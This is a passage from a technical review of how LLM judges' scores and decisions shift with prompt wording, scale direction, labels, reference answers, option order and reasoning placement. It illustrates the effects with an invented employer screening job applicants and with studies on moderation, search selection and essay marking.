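Here $\gamma_{i\ell}$ is how well the description of the score fits the text, $\beta_\ell$ is how much the judge favours that score in general, and $\alpha_s$ is how much it favours the position. If position doesn't matter, all the $\alpha_s$ are equal, so their spread measures the strength of the position preference. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the spread almost unchanged, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by only 8%. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it the most, by about a third.

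The order of the criteria also matters when a single prompt asks for several scores, as when an employer wants separate scores for experience, communication and software skills. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in such prompts and kept the scale fixed. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's place in the list. When Qwen3.5-9B rated stories on how engaging they were, its scores were 0.52 points above its average if that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it if the criterion came fourth. The judges wrote all their scores in one reply, so part of this may come from earlier scores influencing later ones.

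### Labels and the direction of the scale

The numbers can be replaced with letter grades or Roman numerals without changing any of the descriptions. For four of the five judges in the table, both replacements changed fewer scores than reordering the rubric did. Their effect on rank correlation with the reference scores depended on the judge. Letters raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation on all four test sets and lowered GPT-4o's on three. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's on all four, though by less than 0.001 on one, and lowered Qwen3-8B's on all four.

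Li and colleagues nevertheless recommend letters or Roman numerals in general, under the principle of "intentional yet meaningful deviation from convention". Their results support only trying several labels on the judge one intends to use. Even then, the best label on one test set may lead by chance, since many of the differences are about 0.01 and are reported without confidence intervals. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used ordinary numerals throughout, so their results can't be used to check the recommendation.

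A judge may tend to give a particular number regardless of what it stands for. Kim and colleagues test for this by reversing the scale, so that 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "very poor", while keeping the criteria and the text under evaluation the same. To compare the two scores, they convert the reversed score $s$ to the usual direction as $6-s$, or $11-s$ on a ten-point scale.

Suppose the invented employer's judge gives an applicant a 4 on the normal scale, meaning good but not excellent. If it is following the rubric, it gives a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to $6-2=4$, so the two scores match. If it just tends to give 4s, it gives another 4, which converts to $6-4=2$. The applicant has then gone from good to poor because the scale was reversed.

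Like JudgeSense, Kim and colleagues used repeat agreement as the baseline. They ran the normal template twice and measured the effect of reversing the scale as the agreement between those two runs minus the agreement between the normal and reversed scales. On the news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores on the normal scale but matched only 80.8% of them on the reversed one, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 matched a similar share on the reversed scale, 81.9%, but it repeated only 86.2% of its scores on the normal one, so reversal lowered its agreement by about 4 points.

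Seven judges scored material from five test sets at temperature 0. They did worse with the scale reversed in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop was about 25 points on the summaries. Some of the smaller estimates are very uncertain. For example, the estimated drop for GPT-5 mini on BiGGen Bench is 0.8 points, but the 95% interval reaches up to 10. Sensitivity to the direction of the scale isn't confined to one company's models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model was more sensitive than the smaller one on four of the five test sets.

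Like the JudgeSense measure, the cost can make an erratic judge look stable, although Kim and colleagues present it as a fair way to compare judges. On a ten-point scale, Gemma 4 31B agreed with itself across directions in 62.3% of cases, more often than any other judge. It also had the highest cost, 33.3 points, because its scores were much more repeatable than the others' to begin with. An operator who wants to know how many scores would change under a reversed scale needs the agreement rate, 62.3%, rather than the cost.

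A mismatch between the normal and reversed scores also doesn't show which one is wrong. Scales on which 1 is best are less common, so a judge might score accurately on the normal scale and make mistakes only on the reversed one. The evidence is mixed. When Gemma 4 31B scored pairs of responses in which the better one was known, its reversed scores picked the right response about 2.7 percentage points more often than its normal scores did. On the summaries, its reversed scores agreed slightly less well with human ratings.

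Averaging one score from each direction improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but that result compares two runs with one. Kim and colleagues also compared it with two runs in the same direction, using four judges and five test sets. Mixing directions clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in none of the 20 combinations. It therefore probably adds little beyond the benefit of a second run.

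The harm from reversal also depended on the criterion. Six of the seven judges were least sensitive when they checked a summary for consistency with its source, and most sensitive when they rated its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are less sensitive when they have something to check the text against. They treat this as a hypothesis, because safety ratings were among the most sensitive on BiGGen Bench even though their criteria are fairly explicit. If they are right, ratings for an open-ended question about an applicant's suitability are likely to be among the more sensitive.

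### Range and negative numbers

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, compared 16 scales. The scales have 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allow decimals or only whole numbers, and either contain no negative numbers or are centred on zero. Five models used them to score the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. To make the scores comparable, Jo and colleagues converted each raw score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into a number between 0 and 1:

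$$z=\frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

They then compared pairs of scales that differ in only one feature. Changing that feature moved this number by about 0.10 on average and put 18% to 20% of texts in a different third of the range.

These averages are hard to interpret, partly because changing the scale unavoidably moves some scores. A consistent rater who would give a text 0.30 when decimals are allowed has to pick 0, 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale. The nearest option is 0.5, which moves the text from the bottom third to the middle third even though the rater's opinion hasn't changed. Jo and colleagues also don't report repeating any prompt unchanged, and they ran the open models at a temperature of 1, so chance must account for some of the changes.

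Neither objection explains their result for toxicity. When decimals were allowed, the models put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of scales without negative numbers. On scales centred on zero, they put 47% to 52% there. Jo and colleagues think the models read 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt assigns that meaning to the lowest negative number. A mildly toxic comment might then get 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, which converts to

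$$z=\frac{0.4-(-1)}{1-(-1)}=0.7$$

and lands in the top third.

People react to negative numbers in a similar way. In a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues cite, respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. Negative numbers suggest the opposite of a quality, not just its absence. They suit political leaning and sentiment, which have opposite poles, and the models' scores for these were much steadier than for toxicity. Toxicity was the only one-sided quality in Jo and colleagues' study, so other differences between the tasks could have contributed. An applicant's relevant experience is also one-sided, because it can't fall below zero.

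Jo and colleagues tested a more detailed rubric that split each quality into several dimensions, such as insults and threats for toxicity, and had the model score each dimension before giving a final score. The final scores were just as sensitive to the scale as without the rubric. More reasoning by the open models reduced this sensitivity only slightly. The choice of model also had little effect on it compared with the choice of task.

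For one-sided qualities, Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers, where the lowest number means that the quality is absent. They also advise repeating an analysis on at least one other scale. Their results offer less guidance on the number of points, but they found that three-point scales with whole numbers agreed least with human ratings of sentiment. Xu and colleagues also varied the number of points. For five of their six judges, the preference for certain positions was weakest with three or five points. For Gemma 3 27B, this preference roughly doubled between five points and nine. The employer's five-point scale therefore seems reasonable, although neither study involved applications.

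### Scores that crowd towards the middle

Reversing a 1-to-5 scale can't detect a judge that gives everyone a 3, because the reversed score converts back to $6-3=3$. Testing whether a judge avoids the ends of the scale requires cases known to deserve the lowest or highest score.

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four language models from three companies score drawings of clocks, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. A drawing scores 0 if it isn't recognisable as a clock and 5 if it is accurate. The test set had 597 drawings with human scores, about 100 at each level. The models ran at temperature 0 with a rubric describing all six levels.

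GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, about as often as the best image model the researchers had trained for the task. At the ends of the scale, however, its scores were often one point closer to the middle than the human scores. Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, it gave 60 a score of 4 and only 22 a score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly, and GPT-5 showed it again on 386 drawings from Thailand.

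At the ends of a scale, errors can only move scores towards the middle, so every imperfect rater will seem to favour it. The trained image model's errors moved 25.6% of drawings towards the middle, against 34.0% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 does have an additional tendency to favour the middle. But the image model had learned from tens of thousands of scored drawings how human raters apply the scale, while GPT-5 had only the written rubric.

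Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can see the differences between drawings but are reluctant to give extreme scores. They point out that GPT-5 was able to give a 5, since it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. At the top of the scale, however, these numbers better fit a failure to see the differences. Reluctance would make 5s rare, but they should still be more common among the drawings that deserve them. GPT-5 gave a 5 to about a quarter of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to a slightly smaller share of those that deserved a 5, which suggests that it could hardly distinguish the two groups.

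The effect of examples supports this reading. After GPT-5 had seen 30 scored drawings, five for each score, it recognised 52% of the 5s, up from 22%. The improvement was smaller at the bottom of the scale, from 35% of the 0s to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether medical vocabulary in the prompt made the model cautious. Removing that vocabulary made the scores worse, and GPT-5 recognised only 5% of the 5s.

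Most language models used as judges seem to overuse some part of the rating scale, and which part depends on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues found that scores crowded towards the middle for all the models on their task, and they suggest that this may be a general property of such judges. However, judges of text often crowd elsewhere. With Li and colleagues' original template, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured a 4. In Jo and colleagues' study, models put most film reviews in the top or bottom third of the scale and used the middle somewhat less often than people did.

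### Reference answers

A reference answer is a sample answer that the template includes with its score. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed more scores than any other edit for four of the five judges in the table. A large number of changes isn't a bad sign here, because a reference answer, unlike a new order or new labels, gives the judge information about the task. It also produced some of the best agreement with human scores on both test sets where the researchers tried it.

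Reference answers with lower scores are riskier. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write samples that deserved a 1, 2, 3 or 4. When the template included one of these samples, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give other answers a similar score. The sample's score and text changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused this. The researchers first noticed the problem when they added a 4-point sample to a template for evaluating a financial advice assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. If the invented employer adds a typical application with a score of 3 to its prompt, more applicants may get a 3.

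Li and colleagues therefore recommend including a reference answer with full marks, which is their best-supported recommendation. A correct solution in the prompt also made the physics marking more accurate. The scored clock drawings and the worked examples for both ends of the rubric helped too, but they covered more than the top score, so they don't replicate this exact layout. Job applications, unlike physics problems, have no correct solution, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a judge given a single perfect sample marks down good answers that look different from it.

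## When a changed score changes the decision

The invented employer's program only checks whether each score is at least 4. If a new wording moves an applicant from 1 to 2, or from 4 to 5, the decision stays the same. Only a change that crosses the line between 3 and 4 affects who gets an interview. Measuring how rewording affects decisions therefore requires counting those crossings, but most studies report an average instead.

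### Gross and net change

Suppose the employer has 1,000 applicants. Under the original template 200 of them score 3, 250 score 4 and 50 score 5, so 300 get invitations. A new wording lifts 10% of the 3s to a 4, drops 20% of the 4s to a 3 and leaves all other scores alone. Twenty applicants gain an interview and 50 lose one. If $g$ is the number of gains and $l$ the number of losses, then

$$\text{gross change}=g+l=70,\qquad \text{net change}=g-l=-30$$

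Seventy decisions change, but the number of invitations falls by only 30, from 300 to 270.

A manager who compares the two totals sees only the net change. A fall of 30 could come from 30 losses and no gains, or from 130 losses and 100 gains. The average score is even less informative, because it falls by only 0.03 points. If the employer always invites the 300 applicants with the highest scores, every gain requires a loss, so the total stays the same no matter how many individual decisions change.

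The number of decisions that change depends on the cut-off as well as on the number of changed scores. If the employer invited only applicants with a 5, the same 70 changes would not affect any decisions. Some of the 70 might also have happened without any rewording, which is why JudgeSense compares a paraphrase with a repeat of the same prompt.

Another way to measure the change is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of applicants on both invitation lists by the number on at least one. The index is 1 when the lists are identical. Here 250 applicants are on both lists and 320 are on at least one, which gives 250/320, or about 0.78.

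### Comparing groups

Auditors who look for discrimination usually compare averages too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on job applications, consumer credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. Each domain had 12 profiles, and each profile was given 40 different names, each chosen to signal a gender and one of four racial groups. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision about it, and ranked files in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for several side experiments. The main runs used temperature 0 with reasoning switched off, except that Gemini used as little reasoning as its provider allowed.

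An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in any of their three domains. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two paraphrases of the rating and ranking instructions, and neither seemed to turn the ratings against applicants with Black names. Under the first paraphrase, these applicants averaged 3.01, against 3.43 for applicants with White names, and the statistical model put the effect at −0.32. But the experiment's schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which had already averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When the groups were compared on the same applications,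 the effect was −0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.06). The second paraphrase had an effect of −0.02, and a new run with evenly distributed names also gave results close to zero.

This is good evidence that the two paraphrases did not shift the gap between Black and White applicants' ratings by more than about a tenth of a point, but it doesn't show that individual decisions stayed the same. If a new wording raised 10% of the 3s and lowered 20% of the 4s in every racial group, the gap between groups could stay at zero while many applicants gained or lost an interview. Vohra and Ravikiran report average ratings of 3.18 with the original wording and 3.20 and 3.26 with the evenly distributed paraphrases, but not how many applications changed score. They did not reword the yes/no question or any of the instructions for lending and triage.

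Their other null results vary in strength. In hiring, the gap in yes/no decisions was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2, so any difference between groups is probably small. For rankings, they wanted to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places, the largest in the charitable-aid study. They could do so for hiring after collecting more data. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067. When they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings as a check, their method clearly detected those of 0.25 and 0.50 places but not those of 0.05 and 0.10. Names were the only sign of race or gender, so the results may not apply when an application signals them in other ways.

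In sets of four applications of differing quality, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This is about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the data are consistent with the two being equal. The average could mean that 11 in every 100 first-listed candidates moved up one place and the rest stayed where they were, or that more of them moved, some up and some down. How many interviews this would change depends on how many of the four the employer invites. When the four applications were identical apart from names or a minor detail such as a hobby, the models ranked them as tied every time, so being listed first gave no advantage.

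### The direction of error

A yes/no question has a built-in cut-off at the point where "Yes" becomes more probable than "No". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) studied such decisions in content moderation, where a model either flags content as unsafe or leaves it alone. A false alarm is a flag on harmless content, and a miss is harmful content that the model doesn't flag.

Hu changed the prompt in two ways. The first change paraphrased the moderation policy and left the answer options alone. The second swapped the letters of the options, so that "(A)" meant "do not flag" and "(B)" meant "flag". Four small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, judged about 200 items from each of three test sets. Roughly half of the items were harmful. The models' technical reports date from 2024 and 2025, and Hu tested the newer GPT-5.4 mini only with the original prompt, so the results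 below may not hold for current models.

These are some of the error rates, with false alarms first and misses second. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Ethics consists of everyday moral judgements.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12% / 47% | 12% / 51% | 20% / 25% |
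| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |

The paraphrase preserved the direction of error in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, meaning that a model with more false alarms than misses still had more false alarms. This is a weak form of stability, since Llama-3.1-8B kept its direction on XSTest even though its false-alarm rate fell by 48 percentage points. The paraphrase must therefore have changed the verdict on at least 48 of the 100 harmless items. Qwen2.5-7B's error rates moved by at most 4 points on all three test sets, though some of its verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

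Swapping the letters reversed the direction of error in four combinations of model and test set, two each for Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. Hu attributes this to a preference for a particular answer position. OLMo-2-7B's results on Ethics fit that explanation well. It chose "(B)" for almost 90% of items with the original prompt, when "(B)" meant "do not flag", and for about 85% after the swap, when "(B)" meant "flag". Chance is unlikely to explain the reversals, because error rates hardly changed when Hu repeated 25 combinations with different random seeds.

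Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this reversal. OLMo-2-7B was right on roughly 60% of the Ethics items both before and after the swap, although about three-quarters of its verdicts changed. The model stopped missing harmful items and started flagging harmless ones, and because the test set has similar numbers of each, the two changes nearly cancelled out.

They would not cancel out on a platform where harmful posts are rare. If a share $\pi$ of posts is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, Hu's formula for the cost of errors reduces to the overall error rate:

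$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FA}+\pi\,\text{Miss}$$

If 5% of posts were harmful and OLMo-2-7B had the same false-alarm and miss rates as on Ethics, it would be wrong on about 7% of posts with the original letters and about 69% with the letters swapped.

### Equal quality, different selections

Search systems can have a model score several documents in one prompt and then keep those above a threshold. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the documents affects which ones the system keeps. For each query they took 100 documents, scored them in groups of 20, and repeated this with the documents in ten random orders.

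They mainly compared five versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each trained differently. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which depends on the relevance and order of the ten top-ranked documents and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over 18 document collections, the five versions scored between 0.449 and 0.459, so someone choosing between them on this measure would find almost no difference.

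The versions differed much more in how consistently they selected documents. The average Jaccard index between the sets kept under two different orders was 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable. If the sets are the same size, reordering replaces about 20 of every 100 selected documents for the least stable version and about 9 for the most stable. The quality of the selected sets, measured by a score that rewards keeping relevant documents and leaving out irrelevant ones, was nearly the same for all five versions.

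The selected documents can change while ranking quality stays the same, because nDCG@10 depends only on the top ten places, whereas the threshold applies to every document's score. A document ranked fortieth can drop just below the threshold without affecting the top ten. Most of the changed decisions involved documents with scores near the threshold. Of the documents that the system kept under one order and dropped under another, 21.5% were relevant to the query, compared with 43.8% of those it kept under both.

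Very little of this was random variation between runs. With the order fixed, repeated scoring reproduced 98.5% of the selected set. GPT-5.4 had the best ranking quality in the main comparison, at 0.468, but an overlap of only 0.71. Frohmann and colleagues did not measure how much its selections varied between runs with the order fixed, so some of this instability may be random.

Improving the ranking did not necessarily make the selection more stable. When Frohmann and colleagues distributed the documents differently among the groups of 20, the untrained model's ranking quality rose from 0.370 to 0.422, but its overlap stayed at about 0.44. Averaging the scores from ten orders raised the overlap to 0.71 but required ten times as many calls. The most stable version, which was trained with a penalty for scoring the same document differently in different orders, reached 0.84 with a single order.

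The hypothetical employer avoids this problem because its judge scores one application at a time. If the employer put 20 applications in each prompt to save money, a borderline applicant's interview could depend on where their application appeared in the prompt.

### Carrying a result over to another model or prompt

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues found reasons for organisations to be cautious about saving work by copying a prompt that someone else has tested. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three UK universities, using 27 prompts for each model. The prompts combined three levels of detail in the rubric, three levels of information about how marks are usually distributed, and three methods of arriving at a mark.

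These prompts differ in substance as well as phrasing, so a changed mark isn't necessarily a fault. A model given a full rubric ought to mark differently from one that has to infer the standard.

Different features mattered for different models. The detail of the rubric explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's marking error across prompts. The method of arriving at a mark explained 35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude, and information about the distribution of marks explained another 24% for Claude. These percentages are imprecise because each comes from only 27 prompts, and the interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 8% to 60%. Corsi and colleagues report no direct test of whether the models differ, so their conclusion that sensitivity is specific to the model is plausible but not firmly established.

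The best prompt also varied between universities. Gemini gave the most accurate marks at two of the three, with a full rubric at one and no rubric at the other. At the university where the full rubric worked best, Gemini put 74% of essays in the right grade band, while the worst combination of model and prompt put 48% in the right band. That gap overstates the effect of the prompt, because the worst combination used a different model, Claude, and because Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst combinations using the same essays on which they report the results. Still, at each university the worst combination had a larger error than giving every essay the average mark.

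Prompts accounted for only 0.4% to 2.0% of the variation in individual marks, because the essays differed far more from one another. Corsi and colleagues suggest that a poor prompt might still shift each essay by two or three marks. Whether that changes a student's grade depends on how close the mark is to a grade boundary. In the UK, a first-class mark usually starts at 70 and the band below it at 60. An essay with 65 stays in the same band if its mark moves by three in either direction, but an essay with 68 becomes a First if it gains three.

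The most reassuring results come from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GPT-4o to score the explanations that forecasting tournament participants wrote for their predictions. The model scored each explanation on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of statistics or extreme confidence, giving 0 if the pattern was absent, 1 for some evidence of it and 2 if it was clearly present. A weighted sum of these scores predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.51 when the researchers averaged over each forecaster's explanations.

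Karvetski and colleagues then changed the prompt's format in six ways, for example by shuffling the patterns or asking for "zero", "one" and "two" instead of digits. Between 82% and 95% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same, as did between 86% and 93% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

None of the six changes reworded the instruction itself, so this isn't a test of paraphrasing. The agreement percentages are also inflated because most scores are zero. The average explanation contained only about 11 of the 60 patterns, so two sets of scores can agree on the absent ones without agreeing on much else. Another comparison from the same study gives an idea of how large this problem is. With each pattern counted only as present or absent, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 82% of the scores, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56.

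A seventh change, asking about each pattern in a separate prompt instead of all 60 together, had a much larger effect. When Karvetski and colleagues tried this on 500 explanations, only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 75.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched the originals. One of the patterns is an error by the forecaster. GPT-4o found such errors in fewer than 1% of explanations when it scored all the patterns together, but gave 473 of the 500 explanations a 2 when it scored this pattern alone. A rule that rejected every forecast with a clear error would have rejected almost none with the first prompt and almost all with the second. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that scoring related patterns together helps the model distinguish them.

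### When decisions held and when they flipped

Decisions were most stable when the case was far from the cut-off and the edit didn't change the answer options or the surrounding items. Many of the forecasting scores were probably far from the cut-off, since a pattern that is plainly absent gets a 0 in almost any format. Qwen2.5-7B's error rates also changed little when Hu paraphrased the policy. But the same paraphrase halved Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on XSTest, so a rewording that has little effect on one model may have a large effect on another.

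The largest reversals came from edits that a person might not consider changes to the task, such as swapping two letters or splitting one long prompt into 60 short ones. In the search experiments, reordering the documents alone changed the selection, particularly near the threshold.

The effect of a changed score also depends on how many scores the organisation uses. Karvetski and colleagues could average a forecaster's scores over at least ten explanations, so errors could cancel out. A job applicant usually has one application and one score, so no other scores can offset a change. The paraphrases that Vohra and Ravikiran tested left the gap between Black and White applicants' ratings almost unchanged, but it is unknown how many individual applicants would have gained or lost an interview.

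## How text the model has already written changes the score

If the invented employer asks for the two-sentence reason before the score, the judge computes the probability of each score from the template, the application and the reason it has just written. The score then depends partly on which reason the judge happened to write.

### Averaging over possible texts

Let $x$ be the full prompt, including the application, and let $r$ be a reasoning text that the judge could write before its score. The probability of a score $s$ is an average over all such texts, weighted by how likely the judge is to write each one:

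$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,r)$$

Suppose that for one applicant the reasoning text opens in one of two ways. In 60% of runs it opens with a strength, such as ten years in warehousing, and the judge then gives a 4 or better with probability 0.9. In the other 40% it opens with a gap, such as the limited experience with inventory software, and the probability of a 4 or better is only 0.3. The applicant's overall chance of an interview is

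$$0.6(0.9)+0.4(0.3)=0.66$$

Someone in personnel now rewords the template, and the proportions reverse, so that 40% of texts open with the strength and 60% with the gap. The chance of an interview falls to $0.4(0.9)+0.6(0.3)=0.54$, only because the judge opens with the gap more often. The applicant and the score that tends to follow each opening are unchanged.

At temperature 0, the same change can reverse the decision. If the judge always picks the more probable opening and then the more probable verdict, every run under the old template starts with the strength and invites the applicant, while every run under the new one starts with the gap and rejects the applicant.

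When the model gives the score first, no reasoning text comes between the prompt and the score, so there is no sum over possible reasoning texts. The request for a justification can still affect the score because it is part of the prompt.

### Reasons first or score first

Changing the order of the score and the reasons changed some early models' scores a great deal. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models from 2023 rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 was harsher when it gave its reasons first, averaging 5.34, than when it gave the score first, averaging 3.26.

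The prompt also told the models to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When the researchers removed this rule and their other special rules in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. A plausible explanation is that listing issues before scoring gives a model a higher count to apply the rule to.

A later version of GPT-4 scored almost the same in both orders, 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first, but it averaged 6.74 when the prompt asked for a score and no reasons. The model had not yet written any reasons when it gave the 7.69, so the wording of the request for reasons probably caused the higher score. That request included the instruction to "point out the issues", which may have led the model to look for some. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so their results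 don't show which format was more accurate.

More recent work controls better for the effect of the request for an explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer a survey about affordable housing as if they were American residents. Three models answered 90 matched sets of questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. For four questions, each on a four-point scale, the researchers compared the answers each model gave with an explanation to those it gave without one.

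| Model | Same answer, choice first | Same answer, explanation first | Average shift, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.356 |

Putting the explanation first lowered agreement for all three models. The choice-first column shows how many answers changed because of chance or the request for an explanation, without the change in order. Almost none of Gemma's answers did, so the order explains nearly all of its changed answers. About a fifth of Phi's did, and putting the explanation first added only another nine percentage points.

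With the explanation first, 15.3% of Phi's answers became less supportive of the housing and 14.4% became more supportive, so the changes again mostly cancelled out and its average barely moved.

The explanations differed too. All three models mentioned the distance to the development more often when they explained first, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. These results don't establish that writing about distance made the models less supportive, which would be the same problem as with the invented applicant. Phi had the largest increase in mentions but almost no average shift, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of an explanation caused the choice that followed. They also compared the formats with each other and not with real residents' answers, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one.

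### A test against real outcomes

We can tell which format is better when the outcome is known. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) used models that predict whether a shopper will act on an offer, for example by redeeming a coupon. Most of the models were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-27B, meaning they had been trained further on examples of a particular kind of task. Shop records showed what each shopper did.

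The researchers measured ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen customer who acted gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In a test that varied only the position of the decision, AUC was 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the reasoning first.

Their broader comparison used two formats. In one, the model answered "YES" or "NO" immediately. In the other, it wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice before answering. In both, the researchers recorded the probability of a "YES". The immediate answer ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points of AUC. Kraisingkorn and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.003 for this count, but their calculation treats the 13 combinations as independent. Several share a model or a set of customers,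 so the calculation overstates the strength of the evidence.

The size of the loss matters more to an employer than the count, and it depended heavily on training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B did anywhere from 2.2 points better to 3.9 points worse when it reasoned first. Some fine-tuned versions lost more than 12 points. One of these was trained on examples that put the reasoning first, so practice with the format didn't prevent the loss. But fine-tuning didn't always increase it. A version trained on the same kind of US grocery campaigns it was tested on lost 3.0 points, slightly less than the untuned model.

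The reasoning seems to have made the answers worse by leaving out the most useful fact. For grocery coupons, the best single predictor was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. When the model trained to reason first answered immediately, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this history. When it wrote its reasoning first, the correlation fell to 0.31, and only 17% of the reasoning texts mentioned the history. Many used stock phrases about price instead. The version that lost only 3.0 points kept citing the campaign's track record, and its correlation with that record hardly changed.

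Two further checks support this account. Inserting an empty or neutral reasoning block left AUC almost unchanged, so the damage came from the text's content rather than its presence. Combining three runs recovered only 28% of the loss. It should have recovered more if the texts had varied at random around a good average, so most of them seem to have been unhelpful in the same way.

A model that ranks customers better can still make worse decisions at a fixed cut-off. One of the fine-tuned models ranked grocery customers slightly better when it answered immediately than when it reasoned first, with an AUC of 0.697 against 0.682. But its immediate answers gave an average "YES" probability of 76%, so more than half of the customers must have been above 50%, when only 20% redeemed the coupon. After reasoning, the average was 21%, much closer to the actual rate. The immediate answer is therefore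 better for a shop that sends coupons to the 500 highest-ranked customers, but reasoning might work better for one that sends them to every customer above 50%.

This model achieved most of both when it gave a likelihood from 0 to 100 before any verdict, with an AUC of 0.689 and an average likelihood of 22%. The same format lowered the AUC of the model trained on US grocery campaigns by 4.6 points, so it isn't a safe default either.

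### Judges that were steadier with an explanation

Reasoning before a verdict can also make a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models choose between answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a judge's verdicts in the two orders failed to match. Judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, but in a second experiment they gave only the verdict.

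On an easy set, where the answers came from models of very different ability, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of mismatched verdicts rose from 22% of pairs to 36%. On a hard set, where one model wrote all the answers, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. Without an explanation, DeepSeek-V3's rate of mismatched verdicts fell from 47% to 35%, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 41% to 65%.

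The formula may explain why the two sets differ, although Feng and colleagues did not test this. When one answer is clearly better, nearly every explanation the judge might write will favour it, and writing one helps the judge avoid a careless verdict. When the answers are about equally good, the explanation can favour either one, and the verdict is likely to follow the explanation.

Feng and colleagues attribute the mixed results on the hard set to ability, arguing that weaker judges need the explanation and the strongest ones do not. Their figures fit this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges in the study, improved from 50% to 42% without an explanation, and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

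More text before the verdict did not reliably help. In another test, several copies of a model debated, reading one another's arguments before deciding. With debate, Qwen3-4B's rate of mismatched verdicts on the easy set rose from 13% to 33%. One suggested cause is that an early, frequently repeated argument influences everything that follows, even if it is wrong.

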